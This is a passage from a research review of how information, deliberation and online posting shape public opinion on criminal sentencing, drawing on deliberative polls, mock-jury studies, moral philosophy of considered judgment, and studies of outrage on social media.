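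Indermaur and colleagues doubted that the information had changed people's underlying attitudes. They attributed the immediate effect to a change in people's role. Someone answering a pollster is commenting on what the courts do, whereas someone asked to study and discuss the problem is closer to helping decide. When the session ends, the person goes back to being a commentator. On this view, changing how governments consult the public about punishment is more useful than trying to educate everyone.

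A field experiment in the Netherlands studied people who read about criminal trials without acting as jurors themselves. In November 2004 the *Brabants Dagblad*, a regional newspaper, chose 30 subscribers to attend trials in groups of five, accompanied by reporters. Over the following year it printed 20 articles about what these "newspaper jurors" thought of ten serious cases, including rapes and killings. Researchers surveyed the paper's subscribers before and after the series, along with subscribers to newspapers in the neighbouring province that did not run the articles. They matched both sets of answers for 224 people in the first group and 285 in the second.

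The researchers found no effect on 19 of 20 measures. The exception was that the *Brabants Dagblad*'s readers became slightly more likely to think that the public would never be satisfied, however severe judges were. About half of the readers had read at least ten of the articles, and heavy readers were no milder than the others. Twenty articles are a small part of a year's crime news. The articles also gave a mixed message, because the jurors usually praised the judges but were appalled by the crimes. Still, most people would get better information about sentencing this way, if they got it at all, and it did not make these readers less punitive.

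### Two small British dialogues

More recent evidence from Britain comes from much smaller groups. In early 2023 Involve, which runs public participation exercises, brought 25 people together online for three half-day sessions to advise a parliamentary committee on sentencing. *Public Understanding of Sentencing* (Osborne, Castell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants were slightly more lenient after hearing from experts, debating the aims of sentencing in facilitated groups of five to seven, and playing the judge in a sample case.

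The participants ranked punishing the offender among the least important aims of sentencing. They ranked protecting the public first and justice for the victim second, though the second was not on the official list they had been given. Justice for the victim could support a longer sentence as easily as a restorative meeting between victim and offender, so the ranking does not necessarily mean they favoured leniency. The dialogue more clearly changed how participants saw their own role. Beforehand, 8 thought public opinion should influence sentencing and 17 thought it should not. Afterwards, 17 were in favour and 5 against, although they meant influence over policy and still preferred to leave individual cases to judges.

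McNeil (2025) reported a "progressive consensus" in *Public opinion, message framing and deliberative democracy*. After hearing arguments for and against prison and personal accounts of how people had ended up committing crimes, every participant agreed that tackling the causes of crime should come before punishment, including some who had supported the death penalty at the start. Those who began as the most punitive cared most about evidence that prevention and rehabilitation work, and were less moved by accounts of poverty and trauma.

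*How voluntary sector organisations can influence Public Opinion on Crime* (McNeil, 2025), a later review for charities, warns against overstating these findings, since only 17 people took part. The unanimity is also suspicious, because when everyone in a small group ends up sharing the view that the researcher hopes to see, some of them may have just gone along with it. In Manchester, by contrast, 301 people heard from all three main parties, and disagreement about punishment grew.

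### When discussion makes people harsher

The best-known evidence that discussion can increase severity comes from mock juries in American civil cases. In some civil cases, a jury can order the defendant to pay *punitive damages*, a sum meant as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people. Each person first chose an award alone, and then the jury discussed the case and agreed on one. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had chosen alone, and discussion also made the awards more erratic.

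Sunstein and colleagues attribute this "severity shift" to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a higher award can say that a rich company won't notice a small penalty, while a juror who wants a lower one has to defend going easy on a company that has done something wrong, and will find it hard to explain why a particular figure is enough.

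When the mock jurors rated the severity of punishment on a fixed scale instead of in dollars, discussion had a different effect, raising the high ratings and lowering the low ones. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*, in which discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. One common explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the side their group already favours. Another is that people adjust their views to fit in. If polarisation always occurred, deliberative polls on crime would make a punitive public more punitive, the opposite of what happened in Manchester.

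*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes three ways in which small groups could distort opinion: the group could polarise, its members' views could become more alike, or the whole group could move towards the views of its more privileged members. The Manchester data can be used to check the first two. On punishment, the average moved towards the middle of the scale in 18 of the 20 groups, which doesn't fit polarisation. The spread of opinion within the group widened in 15 of them, which doesn't fit views becoming more alike.

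The results probably differ because the mock juries had only the case materials and one another. Participants in Manchester also had a booklet and panels that presented arguments for both sides, so even a group that leaned towards severity heard arguments against severity.

Discussion moves criminal juries in the opposite direction, toward acquittal. In 1988 the psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed studies of mock criminal juries and found that those that began evenly divided were much more likely to acquit than convict. MacCoun and Kerr traced this to the standard of proof. A criminal jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, so a juror who favours acquittal needs to raise just one good doubt, while a juror who favours conviction has to answer all of them. When they told mock juries to use the civil standard instead, under which the more probable account wins,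 the advantage for acquittal disappeared.

This leniency shift concerns guilt, so it doesn't show that talking makes people want milder punishments. But like the severity shift in damages, it supports the explanation that groups move towards the side that is easier to argue for, which depends partly on the rules of the task. No rule tells people discussing a sentence to give the offender the benefit of the doubt. If someone says that a light sentence would insult the victim, the others may find that as hard to answer as the mock jurors found the call for higher damages.

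People's views can also harden without group pressure. Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, asked 286 Germans whether foreigners who had lived in Germany for at least five years should be able to vote. One group read three arguments for the idea and three against. A second group read the same arguments and then wrote replies to a scripted exchange that appeared to come from other participants. A control group read a neutral text about voting. Among people who started out sceptical, 36.7 percent of those who wrote replies became more sceptical, compared with 24.1 percent of the control group.

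The average effect was small, about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The people who wrote replies could also list more arguments than the control group, and their reasoning was more complex. Maier and Bächtiger call this a clarification effect, in which people work out where they stand and then hold that position more firmly. These judgments were better informed by most definitions, but less generous. By contrast, the paper cites live discussions about immigration in the United States and Finland in which sceptics became more permissive. Meeting people who disagree, or who would be affected, may influence views in a way that answering a written argument does not.

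### Time to think alone

Deliberation also gives people time, and time alone might make them less punitive if people punish on impulse and relent when they reflect. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. After seeing the result, a player could give up some money to punish the other. The study focused mainly on moral punishment, which penalises a partner for failing to cooperate.

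*Punishment, fast and slow*, a conference abstract by the same team (Mieth, Philippsen and colleagues), summarises the results. In the first experiment, players under time pressure punished less. In the second, players who had a pause to think about their decision punished more than those who spent the pause on a distracting task. Both results contradict the theory that people punish on impulse. In an earlier study by members of the team, *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), players also punished less when a second task occupied their minds. In a smaller American experiment, participants punished more under time pressure than after a delay, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

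These results don't transfer easily to opinions about sentencing. In the game, punishing costs the player money, so a hurried player may first think of keeping it and decide only after some reflection that fairness is worth paying for. A poll respondent who asks for longer sentences pays nothing at the time. The player is also the person who was wronged, unlike most people who answer a poll about burglars.

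In the third experiment, Mieth and colleagues told players what to think about before they decided. Players who thought about their own interests cooperated less than those who thought about fairness. They also punished uncooperative partners less, but were more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. The effect of reflection depended on what people reflected on, as it did in the American experiment on juvenile detention. Giving people more time will make them less punitive only if they use it to consider a reason against punishment that they had overlooked.

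### When softening is likely

In Manchester the organisers combined balanced materials, mixed groups, moderators and many hours of discussion, so we can't tell from the poll which of these mattered most. The other studies suggest that balanced materials probably matter, because a group left to itself will mostly repeat the arguments its members brought with them. Even so, the German sceptics read equal numbers of arguments on each side and their views still hardened. One-sided materials may produce a bigger shift, but then nobody can tell whether people have reached a judgment or just followed the organisers.

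Polarisation requires group members who already lean the same way, so mixed groups guard against it. Random assignment usually produces mixed groups, provided that people with unpopular views attend. The Irish television audience was unusually worried about crime, so fewer of its members could offer a calmer view. It also had little time for discussion, and *Information and punitiveness* concedes that the event therefore fell short of a deliberative poll. A moderator can help by making sure that people hear the less popular side, which matters most when one side is easier to argue, as in the damages cases.

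Discussing concrete cases can also make people less punitive, depending on the case. A mixed, well-moderated group would probably become milder after discussing a teenager's first burglary, but might not after discussing the rape that the Irish audience saw re-enacted.

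## Why should an informed judgment count for more than a first reaction?

The reason for giving informed judgments more weight must apply whether information makes people more lenient or harsher. People often choose milder punishments once they know more about a case, but some Tasmanian jurors who had been lenient became harsher after reading the judge's remarks. If informed answers were better because they were milder, developers could aim for leniency without asking the public. Philosophers have tried to base the reason on the conditions under which a person judges, and on what a person would want if they knew everything relevant.

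### Judging under good conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls worked out the first approach in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls begins by describing a competent moral judge, meaning anyone with ordinary intelligence who knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what is at stake for everyone involved. A judgment by such a person counts as *considered* if it meets seven conditions:

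1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The conflict is a real one, and preferably of a familiar kind.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the answer.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
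7. The judge does not get the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls included the seventh condition because he wanted to use these judgments to test principles, and the test would be circular if people had already used the principles to reach the judgments. For the same reason, he refuses to define competence by the verdicts a person gives. A judgment in favor of a ten-year sentence can meet all seven conditions as easily as one in favor of a suspended sentence.

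A typical poll answer about sentencing fails the third and fourth conditions, since the respondent has no actual case in mind and has heard from nobody. The Tasmanian jurors did much better on both, but they would have trouble with the sixth because they did not agree on exact sentences. Still, nearly all of them called the judge's sentence appropriate after reading the reasons for it, so their considered judgment may be a range of acceptable sentences instead of a single figure.

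Rawls trusts such judgments because they are made under conditions like those we already rely on when we want to find something out. Knowledge and an open mind help in any inquiry, while fear and self-interest are familiar causes of mistakes. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes considered judgments more simply, as those made when the common excuses for getting something wrong don't apply. We can discard judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they have something to gain.

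A person starts with considered judgments and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit. Rawls calls the result *reflective equilibrium*. In the narrow version, people only remove inconsistencies from what they already think. In the wide version, which Rawls thought was the one that mattered for moral philosophy, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change their views radically. Nobody can consider every argument, so in practice people can only get closer to the wide version.

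Some of the Tasmanian jurors were probably not in reflective equilibrium. After violence trials, many said sentences for violence were generally too lenient but did not want a harsher one in their own case. A juror could reconcile the two views by deciding that their own offender was unusual. Otherwise one of the views has to change, but it need not be the general one, even though the juror knows less about other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people can have considered judgments at any level of generality, and that any of them may give way. A juror could decide that sympathy for the defendant had misled them and that the sentence they had accepted was too short.

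The standard objection is that reflection can make bad beliefs consistent without making them better. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the beliefs a person starts out confident in are credible. Critics add that someone could start out calmly and confidently believing that killing at random is morally required. Defenders reply that the authority comes from the process of reflection, because a view that has faced the relevant arguments and fits with everything else a person believes has more in its favour than an untested one. They concede that a person with a fixed enough commitment may still hold it at the end, much as a determined creationist can follow the outward steps of science and remain a creationist.

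Rawls also admitted that people's starting points, or the order in which they reflect, might affect their conclusions, but he chose not to pursue the question. This is a practical worry for anyone collecting informed judgments about sentencing. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases influenced even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

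### What a fully informed person would want

The second approach treats value as something like colour. Just as a thing is yellow if it looks yellow to normal eyes in good light, a thing is good if people would want or approve of it once they had the facts. *Realism Moral* (2014) places Roderick Firth and Peter Railton among the philosophers who explain value this way. In 1952, Firth imagined an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no personal stake and is consistent. For Firth, whatever that observer would approve of is right. Brandt's 1979 version used a person's own desires, counting a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which he called cognitive psychotherapy.

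Railton's version is a thought experiment, quoted in Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information. He then asks what this improved person, A+, would want A to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises the account as the view that whatever A+ would want A to desire is good for A. The account relies on what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ would want for itself, because the two have different needs. A+ already knows the way home and doesn't need a map, but would want a lost A to look for one.

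Much of the appeal of these accounts is that each person is judged by their own standards. Someone who wants longer sentences because they believe longer sentences prevent burglary mainly wants fewer burglaries. If longer sentences don't prevent burglary, that person has a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on anyone else's values. But Railton's thought experiment concerns what is good for A, and somebody else serves the prison sentence. A perfectly informed homeowner might still be best off if every burglar stayed in prison for decades. Firth's observer is a better model for judgments about punishment, because someone with no personal stake has no reason to favour the homeowner over the burglar.

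The philosopher Connie Rosati raised the best-known objection in 1995: full information may change a person instead of revealing what they value. Norlin (1995) explains the argument in a review. The fully informed adviser has to feel for a blunt person's friends to grasp how the bluntness hurts them. A blunt person without that empathy may not care what the adviser recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. The adviser would have to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference from the inside, and anyone changeable enough to do that would have no settled personality with which to choose between them.

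The same could happen with punishment. A voter might stop wanting to send anyone to prison after fully absorbing what five years in a cell feels like, or want to send many more people there after fully absorbing a victim's terror. We could reasonably ask whether either response still expressed the values the voter started with. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full-information accounts by counting a person's ideals among the things that already motivate them. On that view, a change of heart has authority for a voter who had always wanted to be someone who takes other people's suffering seriously.

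Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments only work against accounts that require *full* information. They may not apply to an account that asks what people would want if they knew as much as they reasonably could. Rosati's own standard was someone free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A person who spends a morning reading a case file comes close to that standard and is unlikely to become a different person. The worry about changing the person is more serious for methods meant to move people emotionally, such as the re-enacted rape trial on Irish television.

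### Four tests that don't favour leniency

These accounts suggest ways to compare a first reaction with an informed judgment that don't depend on which is milder. A judgment has more authority if it rests on fewer factual errors, treats like cases alike, lasts over time, and comes from a process the person accepts.

Informed judgments improve on first reactions most clearly by correcting factual errors. Both the Tasmanian jurors and the Manchester participants got more facts right afterwards, though many errors remained. Giving more weight to informed judgments can also support severity. The Irish television audience chose the same median sentence before and after the re-enacted hearing, but the second choice deserves more weight because the audience knew far more about the case by then.

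The evidence is less clear on whether informed judgments are more consistent. First reactions can depend heavily on who describes the case, as the Canadian experiment with a newspaper report and a court summary showed. But discussion can also make judgments less consistent, as when mock juries' dollar awards became more erratic. The direct test would give informed people several pairs of cases that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, and check whether their sentences match. Most of the sentencing studies gave each person too few cases for that.

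Individual first reactions are unstable. Few people in the Cambridge study chose the same punishments a year later. Informed judgments have a mixed record, since the milder views lasted for months after Manchester but disappeared within nine months in the Australian experiment. This fading does not obviously count against informed judgments, because someone who has forgotten the facts no longer meets Rawls's definition of a competent judge, and their later answer is another first reaction. A fairer test would be to brief the same people again after a year and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

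The remaining test is whether people accept the process even when it goes against them. A 2022 online survey of about 1,000 Americans came close to testing this. Respondents rated their agreement with seven accounts of what makes a social policy good, including that an elected body created it, that it came from thinking about the issue for a very long time, and that it resulted from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagreed. They then imagined a future society whose members were cleverer than anyone alive today, better educated than professors, and determined to find the best solution, and finally that this society had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. Average agreement fell but stayed positive for six of the seven accounts. The exception was the account that a good policy is one the respondent's friends and family agree with.

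Respondents were much more stubborn about the beliefs themselves. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral question in the next ten years. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said they would still think so if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. People may therefore be readier to accept a fair procedure than to give up a belief. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, most of these respondents expected the methods to bring society closer to their own views, and losing an argument in an imaginary society has no real consequences for them. The survey didn't ask about punishment.

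The Tasmanian jurors provide more realistic evidence. At least a quarter of them called the judge's sentence appropriate even though they would have preferred a more severe one.

### Are first reactions any less real?

The criminologist Neil Hutton holds that punitive attitudes are as real as those that follow deliberation. This is a good objection to anyone who says that deliberation uncovers what people "really" think. A person who tells a pollster that courts are soft is not lying and may feel that way for decades, while the milder views that participants brought home from Manchester lasted a few months. Indermaur and colleagues explain the fading by saying that people had moved from the role of commentator to that of decision-maker and back again. This fits Hutton's position well, because both roles are part of ordinary life.

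An attitude can be real and still be a poor basis for a decision. A patient's fear of an operation is real, and the surgeon should know about it, but most patients would not want to base the decision to operate on it. Which opinions we should collect depends on what we want to use them for. A government that wants to know whether people feel protected should ask for their first reactions. If it wants to know how long a particular burglar should spend in prison, it needs to ask people who have heard about the burglar. The same applies to a language model. A user who asks what the public thinks of the courts should get an accurate report of raw opinion, but a user who asks what sentence would be fair is asking for an informed judgment.

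Another complaint is that case details mostly concern the offender. They may describe the offender's childhood, remorse and addiction at length but mention the victim only as the person the crime happened to. This is a fair criticism of some studies. Rose and colleagues' participants read about deterrence but not about anyone who had been burgled, though the Irish audience did hear the victim's statement. The complaint is less convincing against informed judgment itself, because Rawls's fourth condition requires that everyone concerned can state their side, and a competent judge has to give each person's interests the same care as the judge's own. By that standard, a judgment based on a briefing that leaves out the victim is only partly informed.

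A harder objection to answer is that whoever writes the briefing steers the result. Readers of the two Canadian texts formed nearly opposite opinions of the same criminal sentence, and Aharoni and colleagues got shorter sentences just by asking people to list drawbacks of detention. Anyone writing a briefing has to select and order the material, and no one has a formula for doing so neutrally. Organisers can let opposing sides write or check the text, as long as they can agree on who those sides are. They can also give different groups different balanced briefings and see whether the answers converge. If people reach the same judgment whichever version they read, that judgment depends less on the author and deserves more trust than one that depends on a particular briefing.

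### Can retribution survive reflection?

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it does any good. They can accept everything Rawls says about good conditions and still expect reflection to support their view. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues this way, starting from judgments about particular crimes. In one of his examples, a rapist has since had an accident that makes him harmless, punishing him would deter nobody, and the state could secretly let him off. Moore thinks most of us would still say the man should be punished, and that the best explanation is that he deserves to suffer.

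Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice*, tested a version of this case on about 900 online participants. A man with no criminal record rapes a woman, then suffers a head injury that leaves practically no risk that he will do it again. He serves ten years, and his sentence will not influence other offenders. The researchers randomly varied how he felt in prison and whether he tried to make amends by writing letters of apology and asking to work for an organisation that helps victims of sexual abuse. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far justice had been done. The table gives the average ratings.

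| How the offender felt in prison | Made no amends | Tried to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Unhappiness made the punishment seem more just, as Moore would predict, but making amends had about twice the effect. Bauer and Poama call the evidence for Moore's view mixed. A retributivist could reply that suffering is enough for justice and that an apology makes a just punishment even better. Bauer and Poama answer that settling for substantially less justice than we could have is unjust. Few of the sentences that courts impose would meet that standard.

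The experiment also has a limit that matters more for Moore. The man served ten years in every version, so participants rated his mood during a long punishment and never considered a case in which he went free. Some may have thought he got what he deserved even if he enjoyed prison.

Participants' broader views depended heavily on how the researchers asked about them. When they named the most important aim of punishment in their own words, only 12 percent mentioned suffering, while 35 percent mentioned deterrence and 32 percent rehabilitation. When they ranked five aims, 24 percent put giving offenders what they deserve first. But when they rated whether offenders deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits, 70 percent chose the upper half of the scale. Bauer and Poama think some people misread this last question as being about suffering in a punishment that already had some other justification.

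The survey took about five minutes on average, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to the reflective judgments Moore appeals to. But they suggest that many people believe in desert alongside other aims. As with the death penalty, evidence about deterrence gives them no reason to abandon that belief. Moore would also object to Rawls's advice to discard judgments people make when upset, since Moore regards guilt and outrage as ways of perceiving what justice requires. To be neutral, anyone who excludes angry judgments on Rawls's grounds must also exclude those made in a rush of pity.

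### The hard case of eternal punishment

Some people want punishments that almost any moral theory would condemn. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers kept 1,084 respondents after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave contradictory percentages. One survey statement was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

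To avoid counting careless answers, the researchers counted only people who agreed with this statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

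The researchers urge caution about these figures. The samples were not representative, the wording may have shifted in translation, and paid respondents may have read the question as asking whether they dislike evil people. In Pakistan only 13 percent of respondents passed the checks. Even among those, many gave inconsistent answers, since 51 percent endorsed creating hell but only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. A stricter sample of 748 people, who had also shown that they were engaging seriously with the questions, gave similar but somewhat less retributive results.

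Facts and discussion might change these first reactions to a strange hypothetical, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this may not work for fanatics, whom it defines as people with absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. Under some proposals, an AI would do what its users would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. But a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and may regard any change of mind as heresy. The survey cannot test this claim, because nobody in it deliberated and most people who endorse eternal punishment may not be fanatics. The essay also acknowledges that some fanatics might agree to a neutral process of learning if they were sure it would prove them right.

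Some people would probably still want eternal torture after such a process. They could have the facts right, apply their principle to every case, hold it for life and approve of how they arrived at it. None of the four tests would rule them out, because the tests ignore the content of a judgment and so cannot exclude it for being cruel. These people would usually lose a group vote, but only because they were outnumbered, and the survey's figures are not tiny.

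The essay also discusses aligning AI with fixed principles that don't depend on any user's wishes. According to the essay, this is safer if reasonable people choose the principles, but doesn't help if fanatics do. A developer that rules out torture whatever the public concludes would be imposing its own moral limit. It could defend that limit by pointing to the suffering torture causes, but could not claim that the limit came from the public's informed judgment.

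## Is opinion posted online harsher than what people think?

Poll respondents mostly give first reactions, and most say the courts are too lenient. Opinion posted online could be even harsher. Pollsters ask everyone in a sample the same question, whereas people online decide whether to write, what to write and when. Posts can therefore misrepresent public opinion because of who writes them, which posts readers reward, or which events prompt people to write. Researchers have studied these effects in political argument generally, but much less in opinion about punishment.

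### Who writes the comments

More than 90 percent of political content online comes from 10 percent of users, according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026). This skews online opinion if those users' views are atypical. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue in a 2024 review (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*) that social media norms tend to be more extreme than offline norms, which gives people a false idea of what others believe. *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* (Van Bavel, 2026) describes political posts as far more extreme than what most people privately believe.

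A Facebook campaign shows how far comments can differ from other signs of opinion. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts on five racial justice topics, including criminal justice and police reform, to about 135,000 Americans in early 2025. The table shows roughly how many responses the posts drew per 100 people reached. A reaction is a single click, such as a "like".

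| Response | Strongly Democratic areas | Strongly Republican areas |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Supportive comments | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All reactions | 10 | 7.5 |
| Supportive reactions | 9.5 | 7 |

The comments alone gave the impression that most of the audience disliked the posts, although nearly all the clicks were approving. Even in Democratic areas, about 55 percent of comments took a conservative position. Fewer than one in five comments gave a reason for the commenter's position.

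The clicks aren't a fair poll either. Roughly nine in ten people did nothing, Facebook showed the posts to users it expected to respond, and all the posts were progressive. People who agree with a post can just click "like", while people who object have something to explain, so a post supporting longer prison sentences might get mostly replies favoring leniency.

An experiment on Reddit also suggests that disagreement makes people write more. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 commented. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent, but among those who did comment, people wrote more if they found the discussions toxic or thought the group's views were far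 from their own. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since people who argue a lot will also run into more hostility.

In a survey for *Silence and Noise* (2026), participants reported a gap between their private opinions and the ones they express on social media. Only 29 percent said they amplify their true views, and on average participants felt some pressure to conform. Conformity can make a forum look harsher, as when a moderate keeps quiet among angry neighbours, or milder, as when the same person keeps quiet among prison reformers.

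### What likes and shares reward

Readers' approval also affects what people write next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. If the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, their model predicted 2 to 3 percent more outrage from that user the next day. They point out that small effects can add up across a large network. But the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

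Tweet histories can't establish that likes caused the change, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. If three-quarters of the tweets they had scrolled through were outraged, the odds that they would post an outraged tweet first were about five to one. In the second experiment, some participants saw a calm network that gave more likes to neutral tweets, and they learned to post those.

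People therefore seem able to learn restraint in the same way they learn outrage. Newer evidence fits this. *From toxicity to conformity* (Alvisi, Popa and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500 million Telegram messages and found that most users matched their toxicity to that of the chat they were in.

Readers also misjudge the anger behind a post. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they felt about what they were posting with how outraged they seemed to people who read the tweets. The readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. Anyone who tries to gauge public anger about a crime by reading tweets will probably overestimate it, even if the people tweeting are typical of the public.

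Outrage also doesn't necessarily mean wanting more punishment for criminals. The 2021 study counted a tweet as outraged if it expressed feelings such as anger or disgust at a moral wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish. A furious tweet blaming a judge for giving a burglar too harsh a sentence would fit that definition. Some of the tweets used to train the program were about an airline passenger dragged off a plane, and others were about a ban on transgender people in the US military. Liberals also reward hostility. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* examined tweets in which members of Congress discussed their own party or the other one. More toxic tweets got more retweets, and the increase was generally steeper among liberal users.

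Comments can also change the opinions of people who read them. In a second Facebook campaign, Donati and Song showed about a million new users racial justice posts with real comments that were supportive, opposing or a mix of both, or with no comments. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43 percent, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to a racial justice organisation by 7.2 percent. If comments about sentencing work the same way, a harsh minority online could gradually make the rest of the public harsher. The gap between posts and polls would then narrow without the posts becoming more representative.

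### What prompts people to post

People write online about cases that shock them, and few discuss an ordinary fine for shoplifting. Ravid and Dror (2023), in *140 Characters of Justice?*, collected tweets about Casey Anthony, a Florida mother whom a jury acquitted in 2011 of murdering her two-year-old daughter. They kept only tweets that expressed some sentiment, 1,729 from the three days before the verdict and 26,943 from the period after it.

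Big events also make people more hostile. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) followed about 2,800 American Twitter users from the end of 2019 to early 2021 and compared each person's tweets before and after major events. All the major shifts in political hostility followed offline events, such as the murder of George Floyd or the attack on the US Capitol. Hostility may already have been rising before Floyd's murder, so the evidence for a causal effect is stronger for the Capitol attack.

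These events also drew in people who were not usually hostile. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey across many countries, however, found that the same status-driven people are hostile both online and face to face. Both findings could be right if some hostile people post all year and calmer people join them after a shock. Tweets about a notorious crime would then show many people at their angriest, and a poll a month later might find them in a different mood.

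*Morality in the anthropocene* cites evidence that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person, which suggests that the online cases are more extreme. Posts about minor crimes can also affect people. University of Queensland researchers surveyed Brisbane residents and compared their answers with crime data. InDaily Queensland's *Fort Apache, Paddington?* (2022) reports that such posts on community pages can make people feel less safe even where there is little crime.

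However, a short news report does not necessarily make readers harsh. For *Assigning Punishment*, researchers wrote realistic news stories about drivers in Minnesota who had killed someone. Readers who learned very little chose punishments near the middle of the scale. Readers wanted more punishment when the story described morally charged conduct. When it mentioned the driver's immigration status, some stayed near the middle and others became harsher. Which details a story included mattered more than how few it gave, which may also be why the Canadian newspaper account made a sentence look so lenient.

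The choice of cases also affects how harsh online comments are. *Media coverage and public understanding of sentencing policy* quotes a 1999 argument by Hough and Roberts that the news regularly shows people serious violent crimes for which the sentence appears very lenient. People who comment under such stories are mostly reacting to sentences that a journalist has already presented as too short.

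### Posts about punishment itself

Only a few studies have looked directly at what people post about punishment. Ravid and Dror collected tweets about four American homicide cases and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sort the tweets by the theory of punishment they expressed. For the two largest sets, it sorted a 30 percent sample.

| Defendant | Outcome | Tweets collected | Share labelled retributive |
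|---|---|---|---|
| Casey Anthony | Acquitted of murder | 28,672 | 35% |
| Aaron Hernandez | Life without parole | 6,741 | 21% |
| Kimberly Potter | Two years | 161 | 39% |
| Nikolas Cruz | Life without parole, no death penalty | 126 | 74% |

These percentages are not very reliable. When human raters classified a sample of the tweets, they agreed with the model little more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher on the retributive label, where one researcher agreed with the model 85 percent of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance. In the Anthony and Hernandez cases, people were also much more interested in whether the defendant was guilty than in the punishment.

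Even a reliable retributive label would not measure punitiveness, because retribution can justify a light sentence as well as a heavy one. The instructions defined it as giving offenders what they deserve, in proportion to the harm and their intent. Potter was a police officer who said she had meant to fire her Taser when she shot Daunte Wright, a young Black man. Some people wrote that an honest mistake did not deserve prison. Others called two years a slap on the wrist and said that courts go easy on officers who kill Black people. They wanted a longer sentence for Potter, but this does not mean they support harsher courts in general.

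Cruz murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. One person wrote that they didn't believe in the death penalty but that Cruz deserved it. This is the opposite of the pattern among the Tasmanian jurors, who were harsher in general than in the case they knew. Another person praised the juror in Cruz's trial who had refused to vote for execution.

Ravid and Dror point out that experiments also find that ordinary people favour punishment mostly for retributive reasons, so Twitter may represent the public better than its critics expect. But the retributive tweets often came with racist or misogynist abuse, so the researchers are wary of using them to design criminal law. Their sample also favoured strong feelings, because they chose famous killings and dropped tweets without sentiment.

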